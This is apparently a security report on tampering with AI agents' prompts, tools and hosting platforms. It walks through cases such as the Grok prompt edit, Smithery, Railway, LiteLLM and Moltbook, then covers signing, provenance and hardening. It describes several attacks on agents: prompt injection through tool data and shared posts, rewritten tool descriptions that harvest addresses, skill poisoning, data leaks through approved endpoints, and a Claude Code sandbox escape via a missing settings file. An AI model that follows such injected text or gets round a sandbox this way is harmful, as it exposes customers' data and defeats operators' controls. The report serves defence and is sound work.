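- **September to November 2025:** xAI's GitHub page showed in the autumn that the company had last updated the prompts on 2 September. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regular releases, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models.
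- **April and May 2026:** Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. At the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks software projects, dated the last change to xAI's collection to six months earlier.
- **July and August 2026:** xAI published the code of its coding agent, including the main system prompt. The older collection of Grok prompts was still public in August on the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, the company's new name there.

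xAI therefore seems to have kept this promise in part for about six months and then let it lapse. It is possible that the prompts simply didn't change during the following half-year, but that would be surprising for a company that revised them several times in July 2025 alone.

Publication would also do little to reveal tampering if somebody copies the prompts to GitHub by hand, because an intruder who edits the live prompt leaves the public copy unchanged. Willison recommended that xAI update the public collection automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. An unauthorised edit would then appear in public within minutes, as long as the automatic system copied the prompt actually in use.

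There is less evidence on the other two promises. xAI wrote in December 2025 that it monitors public interaction with Grok and responds rapidly to risks. This fits the promise of a monitoring team, but the claim comes from the company itself. No outsider has confirmed that employees can no longer bypass review. The July episode doesn't show that anyone bypassed it, because xAI could have reviewed and approved the passage it later blamed.

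### LangSmith: a monitoring tool that is also a console

Companies often treat monitoring tools as a way to observe agents rather than change them, so they may guard these tools less carefully. LangSmith, the LangChain platform that also runs Prompt Hub, records what agents do so that developers can find mistakes. These records, called traces, can include the data each tool received and returned. The shop's traces would contain customers' names, addresses and orders.

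Miggo Security found the flaw listed as CVE-2026-25750 and reported it to LangChain on 1 December 2025. The cause was much the same as in OpenClaw. LangSmith's Studio page let a link specify which server to contact, and sent the user's login details there without checking the address. If a signed-in user visited a hostile website, the attacker received a session token that worked for five minutes. The speed of the OpenClaw attack suggests that this is long enough for an automated attack.

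An attacker with the token could read traces and system prompts, change account settings and delete projects. An intruder with full access to an account could plausibly also rewrite any prompts that agents load from it, though Miggo Security doesn't list this among the effects. Deleting a project could destroy the records investigators would need.

LangChain fixed its cloud service in December 2025, which protected all its cloud customers at once. Companies running their own copy had to install an update. LangSmith now contacts only servers already listed in the account's settings. This is a stronger fix than OpenClaw's confirmation prompt because it doesn't depend on a user recognising a hostile address. LangChain said in January 2026 that it had found no evidence of exploitation.

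### How the four cases compare

| | Entry point | Possible change | Who could be affected | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A link that leaked a console token | Approvals, sandbox and tool settings, then any command | The owner of each agent whose token leaked | Altered settings, and logs if the owner checks them |
| Lilli | An endpoint with no login and a database flaw | System prompts; no reported change | More than 43,000 employees | Disputed |
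| Grok | Internal access that bypassed review | The reply bot's prompt, which someone did change | Users of the bot on X, for several hours | Strange public replies |
| LangSmith | A link that leaked a session token | Account settings and projects | Each hijacked account and the agents that depend on it | Activity under the victim's name |

CodeWall says of Lilli that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian disputes this, replying that it depends on whether the company records changes to its database and keeps old versions of its prompts. Kiledjian is right, and the Grok case offers some support, since xAI could date the edit to within minutes. But a record is useful only if somebody looks at it, and users exposed the Grok edit because it was absurd. If the edit had made the bot slightly kinder to one company's products, it might have lasted for months.

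The cases also need different defences. A rule that two people must approve each prompt change could have stopped the Grok edit if the software enforced it. It would not have protected Lilli, where an intruder could write to the database without using an approval page. An alert triggered when the live prompt differs from a protected copy could catch both kinds of change.

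## What happens when the hosting platform or build service is compromised?

An intruder who compromises the platform that builds and runs AI agents may reach every customer at once, whereas one who gets into a management console can usually change only one organisation's agents.

Attackers often get in through the build service. Suppose the furniture shop pays a platform to host its order-lookup tool. A build machine follows the instructions in the shop's repository to build an image, then stores it for other machines to run.

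Build instructions can install packages and run scripts, so the platform routinely runs strangers' code. The build machine also needs its own credential to upload finished images to the registry. A customer whose build can read that credential can act as the platform, with whatever access the credential grants.

### Smithery: from one build to 3,000 applications

Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also hosts many of them. In June 2025 GitGuardian, a security company that specialises in leaked credentials, found that an attacker could gain control of nearly everything Smithery hosted by submitting a single server. The attack had four steps, and a different security control could have blocked each one.

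Each author's repository had to include a settings file that named the folder to build from. Smithery accepted any location, including folders outside the repository, and made the folder's contents available to the author's build instructions. GitGuardian submitted a test server whose settings file pointed to the home folder of the account running the builds. Checking that the folder was inside the repository would have stopped this attack, but might not stop one that exploited a different flaw.

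The path flaw exposed a login saved in the home folder for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran Smithery's hosted servers. Smithery's builder needed the login to store finished images. The flaw would have exposed nothing of value if each build had run in a temporary environment containing only the customer's files, and a separate program had stored the image afterwards.

Fly.io uses one type of token for both its image registry and the interface that controls running machines, so only a token's permissions determine which of the two it can access. Smithery's token had excess permissions that gave it access to both. GitGuardian used it to list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and some part of Smithery's own service, and to run a harmless command with full administrator rights on one of them.

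A token that could only store images would have kept the researchers out of the running machines, but an intruder might still have used it to overwrite other customers' images and waited for the platform to start them. Restricting the token to the image just built, and having it expire when the build ended, would have prevented this as well.

GitGuardian then recorded the traffic reaching one hosted server and found an API key for Brave's search service in a client's request. The same method would have worked on the other servers, so an attacker could have collected thousands of customers' keys to hundreds of services.

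According to GitGuardian, most MCP servers rely on permanent keys like this one. OAuth, a standard for granting limited and usually temporary access, would have reduced the damage but not prevented it, because an intruder inside the server could keep collecting new tokens as they arrived.

GitGuardian found the path flaw on 10 June and reported the full attack on 13 June. Smithery replied the same day, replaced the token on 14 June and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account in October 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The account doesn't describe the records behind that finding, and an attacker who only copied keys from passing traffic might have left little evidence.

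### How a compromised tool server changes an agent

Suppose the shop's agent had used one of those servers to look up orders, and an intruder had taken over the server. The agent could then have behaved very differently, even though the shop's repository, image and console would all have looked the same as before and every digest of its files would still have matched.

The intruder's simplest option is to change the data that the server returns. If the server falsely reports that a delivered sofa never arrived, the agent will follow its instructions and offer a refund. The intruder can also put text addressed to the model in the order record. GitGuardian warns that this kind of prompt injection could leak information or even run commands, depending on the agent's other tools. The false delivery record may be harder to catch because it contains no hostile instructions for a filter to detect.

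An MCP server also supplies the descriptions of its own tools each time the agent's software connects. An intruder could rewrite the order-lookup tool's description to list the customer's home address and a copy of the conversation as required inputs. The model would probably supply both, because tool descriptions normally explain what a tool needs. This is closer to configuration tampering than to ordinary injection, since the altered text is there from the start of every new session. Software that kept a copy of the approved descriptions could detect this change, but not one that altered only the tool's code.

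An attacker who compromises the server can also copy the credentials it needs from the agent. The shop's permission settings might require a person to approve every refund, but they restrict only the agent. Someone who has copied the key to the order database can use it directly for anything it allows, even after the platform has cleaned the server, so the shop has to replace the key as well.

### Railway: a similar chain in a real attack

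In October 2026 an attacker took a similar route through Railway, a platform that builds and hosts customers' applications. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the company ran several customers' builds on the same virtual machine and relied on software to keep them apart. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the attacker used a previously unknown flaw to read some of the machine's files from inside a build. One file contained the credential that build servers used to sign in to Railway's internal systems.

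Railway had meant this credential only for build work, but its internal build scheduler accepted it as a trusted client. The attacker used the scheduler to read records of other builds, including some of the secrets passed to them. The credential also gave access to saved copies of source code. One recent build was of Railway's own support site, so the attacker got a copy of the company's internal code and, according to Cooper and colleagues, could use AI agents to search it for more flaws.

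An alert about unusual requests to the image registry reached an engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours after the break-in. Railway replaced the credential at 17:28, believed it had contained the attack and let customers build again. It didn't yet know that the attacker had its code. Railway shut the attacker out at 09:24 the next morning. By then, the attacker had decrypted environment variables, where applications usually keep keys and passwords, from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

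A separate virtual machine for each build would have been a stronger barrier at Railway. A path check like the one Smithery lacked would not have helped, because nobody at Railway knew about the flaw. Smithery gave its token too many rights, whereas Railway intended its credential to have narrow rights but one of its own systems failed to enforce them, which shows that limiting a credential does little unless every system that receives it checks those limits.

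Railway believes the attacker wanted AI model keys to sell. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports roughly $740,000 in resulting unauthorised AI use.

The attack was one of many that month. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, a report for Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and later added three more. They found no single flaw or supplier behind all the incidents, but every public account described attackers searching for stored variables, especially keys to AI services.

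Read and McCarthy also tracked two companies' keys after one of these thefts. Someone tested both within 30 minutes. Heavy use of one key didn't begin until four days later, when the thieves made about 800,000 model requests in thirty hours. If the customer had replaced that key within a day or two, they would have avoided nearly all of the cost.

An attacker read about 3.2 million variable records belonging to 321,810 accounts at Zeabur, a smaller platform. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired and that the company had missed them when it replaced credentials after a breach in August.

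Zeabur, which is closing at the end of the year, first told customers that the October attack affected only its shared cluster, where customers' applications run side by side. Investigators later found unauthorised access to some dedicated servers too, according to the Taiwanese news report *Zeabur宣布將停止營運* (孫, 2026). A dedicated server protects a customer from other customers' applications, but it may do little against someone who holds the platform's credentials.

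### LiteLLM and Moltbook: wide reach, different depth

A compromised release can spread as widely as a compromised platform. LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that passes an organisation's requests to many companies' models and therefore often holds the keys to all of them. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two credential-stealing releases of LiteLLM to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the upload to a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, as durabletask's did in the May attack.

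The two main accounts disagree about how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, which over 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, well above the package's usual total of roughly 1,700 a minute. Over the longer period, the rate is nearly 800 a minute, from which PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations simply took the newest version. The number of organisations affected must be much smaller than 119,000, because one company's build service can download the same package many times a day.

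Unlike a hosting platform, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not run its members' agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that at the end of January 2026 anyone on the internet could read and write the network's entire database. The database held access tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, which belonged to only about 17,000 people.

On Moltbook, an intruder with a stolen token could post as someone's agent but could not change that agent's prompt or tools. Write access to the posts was more dangerous, because thousands of agents read them and an intruder could have added hostile instructions to a popular post. Moltbook's maintainers first protected the tokens but left the posts editable. They fixed this 75 minutes later, after Wiz edited a post to show that it was still possible.

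| Case | What an intruder could reach | Scale | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery | Running tool servers and the keys sent to them | 3,243 applications | None found |
| Railway | Stored keys and other secrets | Up to about 100,000 workspaces | About $740,000 of AI use |
| LiteLLM | Credentials on machines that installed the release | Over 119,000 downloads | The releases contained code to steal credentials |
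| Moltbook | Posts, private messages and access tokens | 1.5 million registered agents, about 17,000 owners | None described by Wiz |

The scale figures in the table count different things and are a poor guide to severity. Smithery has the smallest figure, but an intruder could have gained the deepest control there by running any code inside the tools that agents relied on. An intruder at Moltbook, which has the largest figure, could influence an agent only through posts that its model might ignore.

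### Is it safer to host an agent yourself?

After that October, moving everything to the shop's own server looks attractive. A central platform attracts skilled attackers because one breach can gain them so much, and its customers can't inspect or fix the build machines.

Customers also depend on the platform for information. On 30 October, Northflank, another hosting platform, told customers to assume that all their variables had been decrypted, but it had not yet explained how the intruders got in or how many customers were affected (KIberblick, *Northflank*, 2026). A platform's response can also disrupt customers. In *Security Disclosure*, Cooper (2026) told every Railway customer to replace all stored secrets while the company paused all deployments, so nobody could release a new version.

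The case for central hosting is that one competent team can protect thousands of customers who would not have protected themselves. Smithery's customers got the fix within two days without installing anything, whereas every owner of an exposed OpenClaw installation had to update it.

In December 2025, intruders used a flaw in Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, to run cryptocurrency-mining programs inside some Railway customers' applications. Dunnagan and Chen, writing for Railway, report that engineers received an alert at 07:05 and had identified a malicious process by 08:30. Railway then blocked the process and suspended new builds that used the vulnerable versions, according to Plushcap's *Incident Report*, a summary of their post. A shop with its own server would have had to notice the mining itself, and small shops don't usually have an engineer on call at that hour.

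Attackers can also work through scattered servers very quickly. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* that the campaign lasted ten days. Some of those servers may not have been self-hosted, but the speed makes it harder to assume that a small installation is too obscure to attack.

Self-hosting doesn't always remove the risk from other customers. OSV's *CVE-2026-73659* describes a flaw in Trigger.dev, a system for running background tasks, that affected self-hosted installations shared by several organisations. Someone with one project's key could read or overwrite another organisation's task data because the software, like Smithery's, failed to confine a file path. An agency that runs one installation for ten clients is in effect a small hosting platform, probably without a platform's security staff. Version 4.5.0 fixes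 the flaw once the operator installs it.

In the LiteLLM compromise, users' update habits mattered more than where they hosted the software. The bad releases affected people who installed the package themselves. They did not affect users of LiteLLM's hosted service, or people who ran the official container image on their own machines, because that image uses fixed versions of its packages. A self-hoster who had fixed the version, or who followed PyPI's suggestion to wait a few days before installing new releases, would have been just as safe.

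Nobody seems to have measured whether using a hosted platform or self-hosting leads to more break-ins per agent. Counting news reports would be misleading, because a platform with 300,000 accounts has to announce a breach, while a company that hosts its own agents may never discover one. On the evidence available, a small team with nobody to update and monitor a server is probably better off with a platform that isolates each customer's builds. An organisation with a capable security team has more reason to host its most powerful tools itself.

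The choice can also differ from tool to tool. The furniture shop could leave its opening-hours lookup on a shared platform, where a compromise would mean some wrong opening hours, and keep the refund tool and its key on a server it controls. If a platform has to store a key, the storage setting can matter. When its hosting platform was breached in April 2026, Vercel (2026) initially found that the breach had exposed affected customers' variables stored as non-sensitive, which its systems could turn back into readable text. Marking a key as sensitive is therefore worthwhile, and giving each tool a separate key with a low spending limit would help protect the shop if that setting failed.

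## How can a team confirm that the agent it runs is the one it reviewed?

Even if the furniture shop's team reads every line of its support agent's configuration, a file can change between the review and the launch. The team therefore needs evidence that the version that starts is the one it approved. Developers already have tools that provide this evidence for ordinary programs. The same tools work for prompts, settings and skills, which are also files, but they work less well for anything the agent loads from somebody else's server.

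### Version control, review and pinned packages

The team should first put the agent's prompt, tool definitions, permissions and hooks under version control along with its code. A version control system such as Git records every change to a set of files. Git computes each saved state's identifier from its contents, so nobody can alter an old state without changing its identifier. If staff edit the prompt only in a management console, the team has no approved copy to compare it with.

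Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of industry guidelines for grading how well a project protects its source files and builds. The current version is 1.2, released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). The table summarises the levels in its *Source* and *Build* tracks.

| Level | Source files | Builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control | A record shows how the package was made, but anyone can forge it |
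| 2 | Nobody can rewrite the history, and a record shows who changed what | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The repository's host enforces the organisation's rules | Builds cannot influence one another or reach the signing key |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | No such level |

Source level 4 would have made the Miasma attack on durabletask harder, because one stolen account would not have been enough to add the five files. The approval has to cover the final version, so an author can't get a harmless change approved and then add a line. But an organisation may exempt automated accounts, such as those that update packages. A team should not let an exempt account change instruction files or permissions. Reviewers can also miss what they can't see, such as the hidden characters in Karliner's demonstration.

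A build usually downloads packages that are not in the repository. If the package list asks for the newest version of each, two builds from the same reviewed files can contain different code. Pinning a package means naming one exact version, preferably by its digest. Security fixes then don't arrive until somebody updates the pin. Pinning a skill doesn't pin the packages fetched during its installation, and *Skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that these can come through several package managers at once.

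### Digests and signatures

Comparing digests shows whether two copies of a file are identical. With a sound algorithm, nobody can feasibly make a different file that has the same digest. But a digest doesn't show which copy somebody approved, and an intruder who can replace a file can often replace the digest stored next to it.

A signature ties the digest to a signer. Traditionally, the signer had to protect a secret key from theft for years. Sigstore, an open-source project, replaces that key with an ordinary login. Sigstore's *Overview* explains that the signer proves an identity, such as an email address or a named automated workflow, and receives a certificate that soon expires. The signer's software creates a key, signs the file and discards the key. A public log that nobody can edit without being noticed stores the digest, signature and certificate.

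A successful Sigstore check proves that someone who controlled a particular identity signed exactly this file while the certificate was valid. The team has to specify which identity it expects, or a file that an intruder signed with a personal account will pass. Knowing which identity to expect is easy for the team's own files and harder for other people's packages. According to *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), SLSA offers three ways to form that expectation. A team can accept whatever the first release carried and treat later changes as suspicious, rely on a statement from the producer, or read the expectation from the source repository.

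Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that an intruder who takes over an identity may obtain valid certificates. The public log makes this detectable, but Sigstore leaves the monitoring to users. The shop would need an alert for any signature in its name that did not come from its own release process.

### Provenance

Provenance is a signed record of what source an artefact was built from, how it was built and when. It would have exposed the malicious durabletask packages of 19 May, because the project's build process never made them. The malicious files in the commit of 5 June were in the repository, however, so a package built from that commit would have carried an accurate record that did not expose them. Under SLSA, an artefact's level also doesn't extend to its dependencies, which need their own checks.

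SLSA's build record covers one step, but another open-source project, in-toto, can cover all of them. in-toto's *Getting started* describes a signed plan, called a layout, that lists each step, who may perform it and which files it may create or change. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it, and a final check compares the records with the plan. The shop could use in-toto to require a security scan between the build and the release.

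A layout could also block NVIDIA's demonstration attack, in which a library wrote a new AGENTS.md file during the build. The layout would have to prohibit unlisted files explicitly, because in-toto allows them by default. The record includes only the files that the team chose to track, so a team that tracked the program but not the rest of the folder would miss the new instruction file.

in-toto also provides a common format for signed claims about an artefact, such as SLSA provenance or the result of a scan. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches a claim to its artefact by digest alone. Renaming a skill therefore doesn't separate it from its scan result, but changing one character in it does.

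### A worked example

Suppose the shop has reviewed release 14 of its support agent and written this manifest, a list of the agent's parts. The digests are invented and shortened.

```
release:      support-agent 14
prompt:       system_prompt.txt              3f9a...
tools:        look_up_order, issue_refund    b71c...
permissions:  issue_refund = ask a person    e204...
skill:        book_delivery (whole folder)   90dd...
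model:        "provider-model-latest"        c6e3...
signed by:    the shop's release workflow
```

The signature covers the whole manifest. Before an agent starts, a program verifies the signature and the signer, computes a new digest for each part and compares it with the one in the manifest. If anything differs, the agent doesn't start. Sigstore's *Software safety, integrated* lists a Policy Controller that can enforce signing rules in this way across a cluster of machines.

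Now an intruder wants the agent to issue refunds without asking a person. The table shows how far each attempt gets.

| What the intruder does | Where deployment stops |
|---|---|
| Changes the refund permission to "allow" | The permissions digest no longer matches e204... |
| Also puts the new digest in the manifest | The manifest's signature is no longer valid |
| Also signs the new manifest with a personal account | The signer isn't the shop's release workflow |
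| Brings back release 9, which allowed automatic refunds | Nowhere, unless the check also requires the current release |
| Gets the change approved and released normally | Nowhere, because the shop itself has signed the change |

Old releases are an easy risk to overlook because their signatures remain valid. in-toto's layouts expire, which limits how long an intruder can reuse one. The team could also keep a separate signed record of the current release number.

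Two practical problems can make a team turn off such a check. One is that computers can write the same settings with different spacing, which changes the digest but not the meaning. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes a system that avoids this by converting each agent card, a file that describes an agent, to a standard form before computing the digest. The other problem is that a strict check blocks every team that hasn't started signing. Red Hat therefore recommends recording failures for a while before enforcing the check.

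The check runs only at deployment. If the platform's console lets someone edit a running agent's prompt, as happened with Grok, the team will notice a change only if it repeats the check after launch.

### Changes that pass the same check

Suppose instead that `look_up_order` runs on another company's MCP server, and the server's operator changes the tool's description after the review, as an intruder could have done at Smithery. The shop's tool file contains only the server's address, so every digest still matches and the signature is still valid. The agent therefore starts with a description that nobody at the shop has read.

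The model line has the same weakness. "provider-model-latest" is an alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer model at any time. When that happens, the manifest's text and digest stay the same, but the shop has a different model. Similarly, SLSA's source rules for code say that a tag should always identify the same version, and they don't count movable names such as "latest" as tags.

Tool servers change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 515 MCP servers with 9,273 past versions, an average of 18 each. Many of those updates may not have changed the tool descriptions, but a server that a team reviews only once will probably change afterward.

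The shop can add a digest of the approved tool description to the manifest and check it each time the agent connects. For the model, it can name a fixed version if the provider offers one, but it has to trust the provider not to change that version, because it can't compute a digest of weights it doesn't have. The bill of materials that Chu proposes for agents also relies on the provider's statement when a model is closed. The manifest should show which entries the shop can check itself and which rely on the provider's statement. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes kBs-aibom, a program that lists the parts of a running AI system and labels each detail as declared, inferred or unresolved. In the shop's manifest, the model would be "declared".

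A matching manifest also can't correct a poor review. If the shop had copied an agent with the hidden proxy that Noma found, every later check would have passed because the proxy was there from the start. Listing the model address in the manifest would at least have let a reviewer question it.

### Remote attestation

On a hosting platform, the deployment check runs on machines the customer doesn't control. An intruder who controls those machines can skip the check and report that it passed. Remote attestation addresses this by having hardware report what software is running.

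As the server starts, its processor or a separate security chip computes digests of the software being loaded. The customer sends a random number, and the hardware signs the number and the digests with a key that the customer can trace to the manufacturer. The number prevents an intruder from passing off an old signed report as current. The customer compares the digests with those of the approved release.

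The main benefit is that the shop can withhold its order-database key until the report matches. If an intruder replaced the shop's image in the platform's registry, the altered agent might start, but it wouldn't receive the key. Some processors also encrypt the agent's memory, which makes it harder for anyone at the platform to copy the key later.

The shop still has to trust the manufacturer, the hardware's built-in software and whoever maintains the list of approved digests. Researchers have also used physical access to extract signing keys from such hardware in the laboratory, and a hosting platform has physical access to all its servers.

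A report usually covers only what the machine loaded at startup, so it would not have revealed the command that GitGuardian ran on a live machine at Smithery. It also doesn't cover a remote tool or model, unless the company running it provides its own report.

SLSA's *What's new*, a working draft, describes a Build Environment track that applies similar ideas to build machines. The track covers checking the integrity and origin of a build platform's main components. SLSA version 1.2 doesn't include this track.

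### Valid signatures on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid provenance under the name of TanStack, a group of popular web-development libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that one of TanStack's automated workflows ran code from a stranger's proposed change with the project's privileges. That code left altered files in a cache of reusable files, which the release workflow later used. The altered files then read the workflow's identity token from memory and published the packages. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow, so a team that checked for the expected builder would have accepted the packages.

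Several reports said the packages met SLSA's build level 3. The SLSA project says the builder reached only level 2, and that level 3 would have prevented the attack. The project has an obvious interest in defending its own standard, but the published requirements support it, since level 3 forbids letting one build alter another through a cache or letting a build read signing secrets. The project also points out that both workflow runs that published the packages ended in failure. An alert for failed runs that publish packages could have exposed the attack within minutes, without relying on the signatures.

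A better builder would not have protected the Red Hat packages that Miasma infected three weeks later. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attacker used an employee's stolen GitHub account to add commits outside the reviewed history. Red Hat's build service then faithfully built the malicious source and attached valid provenance. A rule that also required proof of two-person review should have blocked the packages, because the commits never went through review. The two cases are a good reason to check the source and the build separately.

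### A signed tool that leaks data

Sometimes the rightful publisher signs malicious code. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built and properly signed a tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool worked, but it also kept a salary sheet from an earlier request and attached it to the next invoice it sent to an approved text-recognition service.

MCPGuard-Dynamic is Meta's software for restricting the files and network addresses that an MCP tool can use. In tests with its strongest controls on, it blocked every direct transfer to an unapproved address. But the hidden routine leaked data in all three trials under each of seven configurations, because it used an address that the policy allowed. In a wider test of 91 variants, a list of approved addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's server and none of the 20 that used an approved address.

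The harm depends on who can read the data at the approved address. If the attacker has no access to the text-recognition service, the salary sheet still reaches a company that shouldn't have it, but the leak is much less useful to the attacker. Aun and colleagues assume that the attacker may control any destination, which is cautious but realistic when the tool's publisher also runs the service it contacts. They propose running each request in a fresh copy of the tool that receives only the data its destination may see, and they detected no leaks in 153 attack runs.

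### Harmful skills that an agent writes itself

Some agents turn records of successful tasks into new skills. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an attacker can corrupt such a skill without editing it or falsifying any task. The attacker chooses which real successes the agent learns from and attaches notes about why they succeeded.

Suppose the shop's agent writes skills from records of past cases. An attacker selects fifteen real cases in which a sofa never arrived, each with a note that an immediate refund made the customer happy. The refund was right in those cases, but the agent writes a skill that recommends immediate refunds without mentioning that the sofa must be missing. The advice is wrong for most customers, even though every record is true.

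Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two language tasks and a programming task, not on refunds. They used two systems that turn experience into skills and allowed the attacker fifteen records. The attack succeeded in 17.86% to 95.71% of cases across the six combinations of task and system, but the paper's summary gives only the highest figure. An older attack reached 93.55% in the setting where the new attack did best, so the setting accounts for much of the high rate. The damage there was still severe, as the agent's accuracy at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing fell from 78.57% to 3.81%, far worse than guessing.

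The attack also succeeded more often with more records. In the same setting, its success rate was 23.5% with five records and 73.5% with ten. In some tests, the attacker's notes were essential. On one language task, the attack cut accuracy from 94% to 24%, but without the notes accuracy was 96%. Restricting who can select and annotate the records may therefore prevent much of the harm, at least for this version of the attack.

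The shop's manifest would show that the skill had changed, because a newly written skill has a new digest. But an agent that learns is supposed to change its skills. If the shop signs each new version automatically, it will also sign the harmful one. If a person reviews each version, the missing condition will be hard to spot by reading because the advice still looks plausible. Testing the new skill on cases where the advice should not apply, such as a customer who simply dislikes the sofa, would be more likely to reveal the problem.

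### How widely do teams use these checks?

Signed skills are new. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature that covers a skill's whole folder, including its scripts and reference files. In strict mode, the check fails if somebody adds an unsigned file. NVIDIA scans and reviews each skill before signing it, but states that "signing does not prove a skill is safe".

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that software require a person's approval for every action an agent can't undo when it uses an unverified skill. With a verified skill, the agent would need approval only for actions outside the skill's declared abilities. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes signed credentials that tie a skill to one agent's identity, so that another agent can't present them as its own.

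Researchers have also proposed bills of materials, or ingredient lists, for agents. The version in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records each installed skill's digest, permissions, dependencies and known flaws, in a format that existing security software can read. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) instead proposes recording which skills took part in a particular run. After an incident, the shop could use that record to find which customers' conversations involved a bad skill, whereas a list of installed skills would show only that the skill was present. Some products already record parts of this information, but the full record is still a proposal.

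Nobody seems to have counted how many published skills are signed, but figures for ordinary packages suggest the share is small. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that the share of packages with signed provenance ranged from 2.0% to 6.6% across the main registries for Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to their source code, so users could not easily compare those packages with their source either.

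A team that refused every package without provenance would therefore be unable to use most packages. A team can still require signatures on its own prompts, permissions and manifests, because it controls both the signing and the checking. For other people's packages and skills, it can use a digest to pin the exact version it reviewed, which works whether or not the author signs anything.

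## What does a hardened environment for a new agent look like?

A signed manifest lets the furniture shop's team tell whether its agent has changed. A hardened environment makes the agent harder to change and limits the harm from any change that succeeds. Part of it protects the machines that build the agent's image, and the rest protects the agent once it is serving customers.

### The build side

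Every build runs code that the team didn't write, so the team should plan for some of it to be malicious. Each build should run in a new virtual machine that the platform destroys when the build ends. A malicious package then can't read another build's files or leave altered files behind for the next one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, includes sandboxed infrastructure and credentials that expire with the job among its prerequisites for using agents.

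The build machine should hold no secret that still works after the build ends. It has to download packages and hand over a finished image, and neither job needs a credential with broad permissions. A read-only credential is enough for private downloads. A separate program can collect and store the image, which avoids the setup at Smithery, where outside code ran next to the upload credential.

The build should also be able to connect only to the company's own copy of the package registries. A malicious package could still run, but it couldn't send out what it found or fetch a second program. The copy also makes it easy to hold back new releases for a few days.

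OpenAI's hosted version of Codex separates these risks by dividing the work into two phases. The setup phase has network access and secrets so that it can install packages. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, so the agent can't leak them, and leaves the network off unless the customer turns it on. But a malicious package that runs during setup can still read the secrets and send them over the network, so a team should give that phase only secrets whose theft would do little damage.

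Signing belongs in a separate service, so that an intruder inside the build can't steal the signing key. At TanStack, by contrast, code inside the release workflow could read its publishing token. The build machine hands over the finished image, and the service checks which commit and build process it came from before signing it. An intruder could still submit a malicious image, so the service should refuse anything that doesn't come from a reviewed commit.

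### The running side

The account that runs the agent should be able to read the agent's configuration but not write to it. Working files belong in a separate folder, which the platform deletes after each session. Any limit that matters should also be enforced in software. The team should build the shop's £100 refund limit into the refund tool, which can then reject a larger amount whatever the model requests.

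The agent's machine should reach only the addresses it needs, which for the shop are the model gateway, the order system and the payment service. In Codex, commands have no network access by default, but if a user turns access on without turning on a separate filtering feature, that access is unrestricted. The filter checks whether a public name leads to a private address, but OpenAI describes this check as best-effort and advises customers who face that threat to enforce limits lower in the network too. A list of approved addresses also can't stop leaks through an approved service, as Aun and colleagues found with their salary sheet.

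The platform should supply secrets when a session starts instead of storing them in the image, and it should pass each secret to the tool that needs it without showing it to the model. If the platform restores an agent from a snapshot, the agent has to fetch its keys afterward.

Staff should reach the management console only through a private network or a company sign-in page. This would have hidden the exposed OpenClaw panels, but it wouldn't have stopped the token theft, which went through the user's own browser. The console must therefore also check where connections come from, and it should require a new sign-in before anyone changes permissions. An organization that uses a vendor's hosted console may be unable to take it off the internet, and would then have to rely on strong sign-in and a short list of administrators.

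### The settings file that did not exist yet

Making configuration read-only is harder than it sounds. *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (CVE Program, 2026) describes CVE-2026-25725, in which Claude Code's sandbox left the project's settings folder writable and made one named file inside it read-only. A second settings file had no protection if it was missing at startup, so hostile code could create it.

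The record gives a severity of 7.7 out of 10. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed no known exploitation on the day of publication, 6 February 2026.

The sandbox protected only files that already existed, but it needed to protect every location that Claude Code would later read. New projects are the most likely to lack a settings file, so they had the weakest protection. Creating an empty, read-only settings file in advance would have closed this gap. A sounder design makes the whole folder read-only and then opens the few places where the agent has to write.

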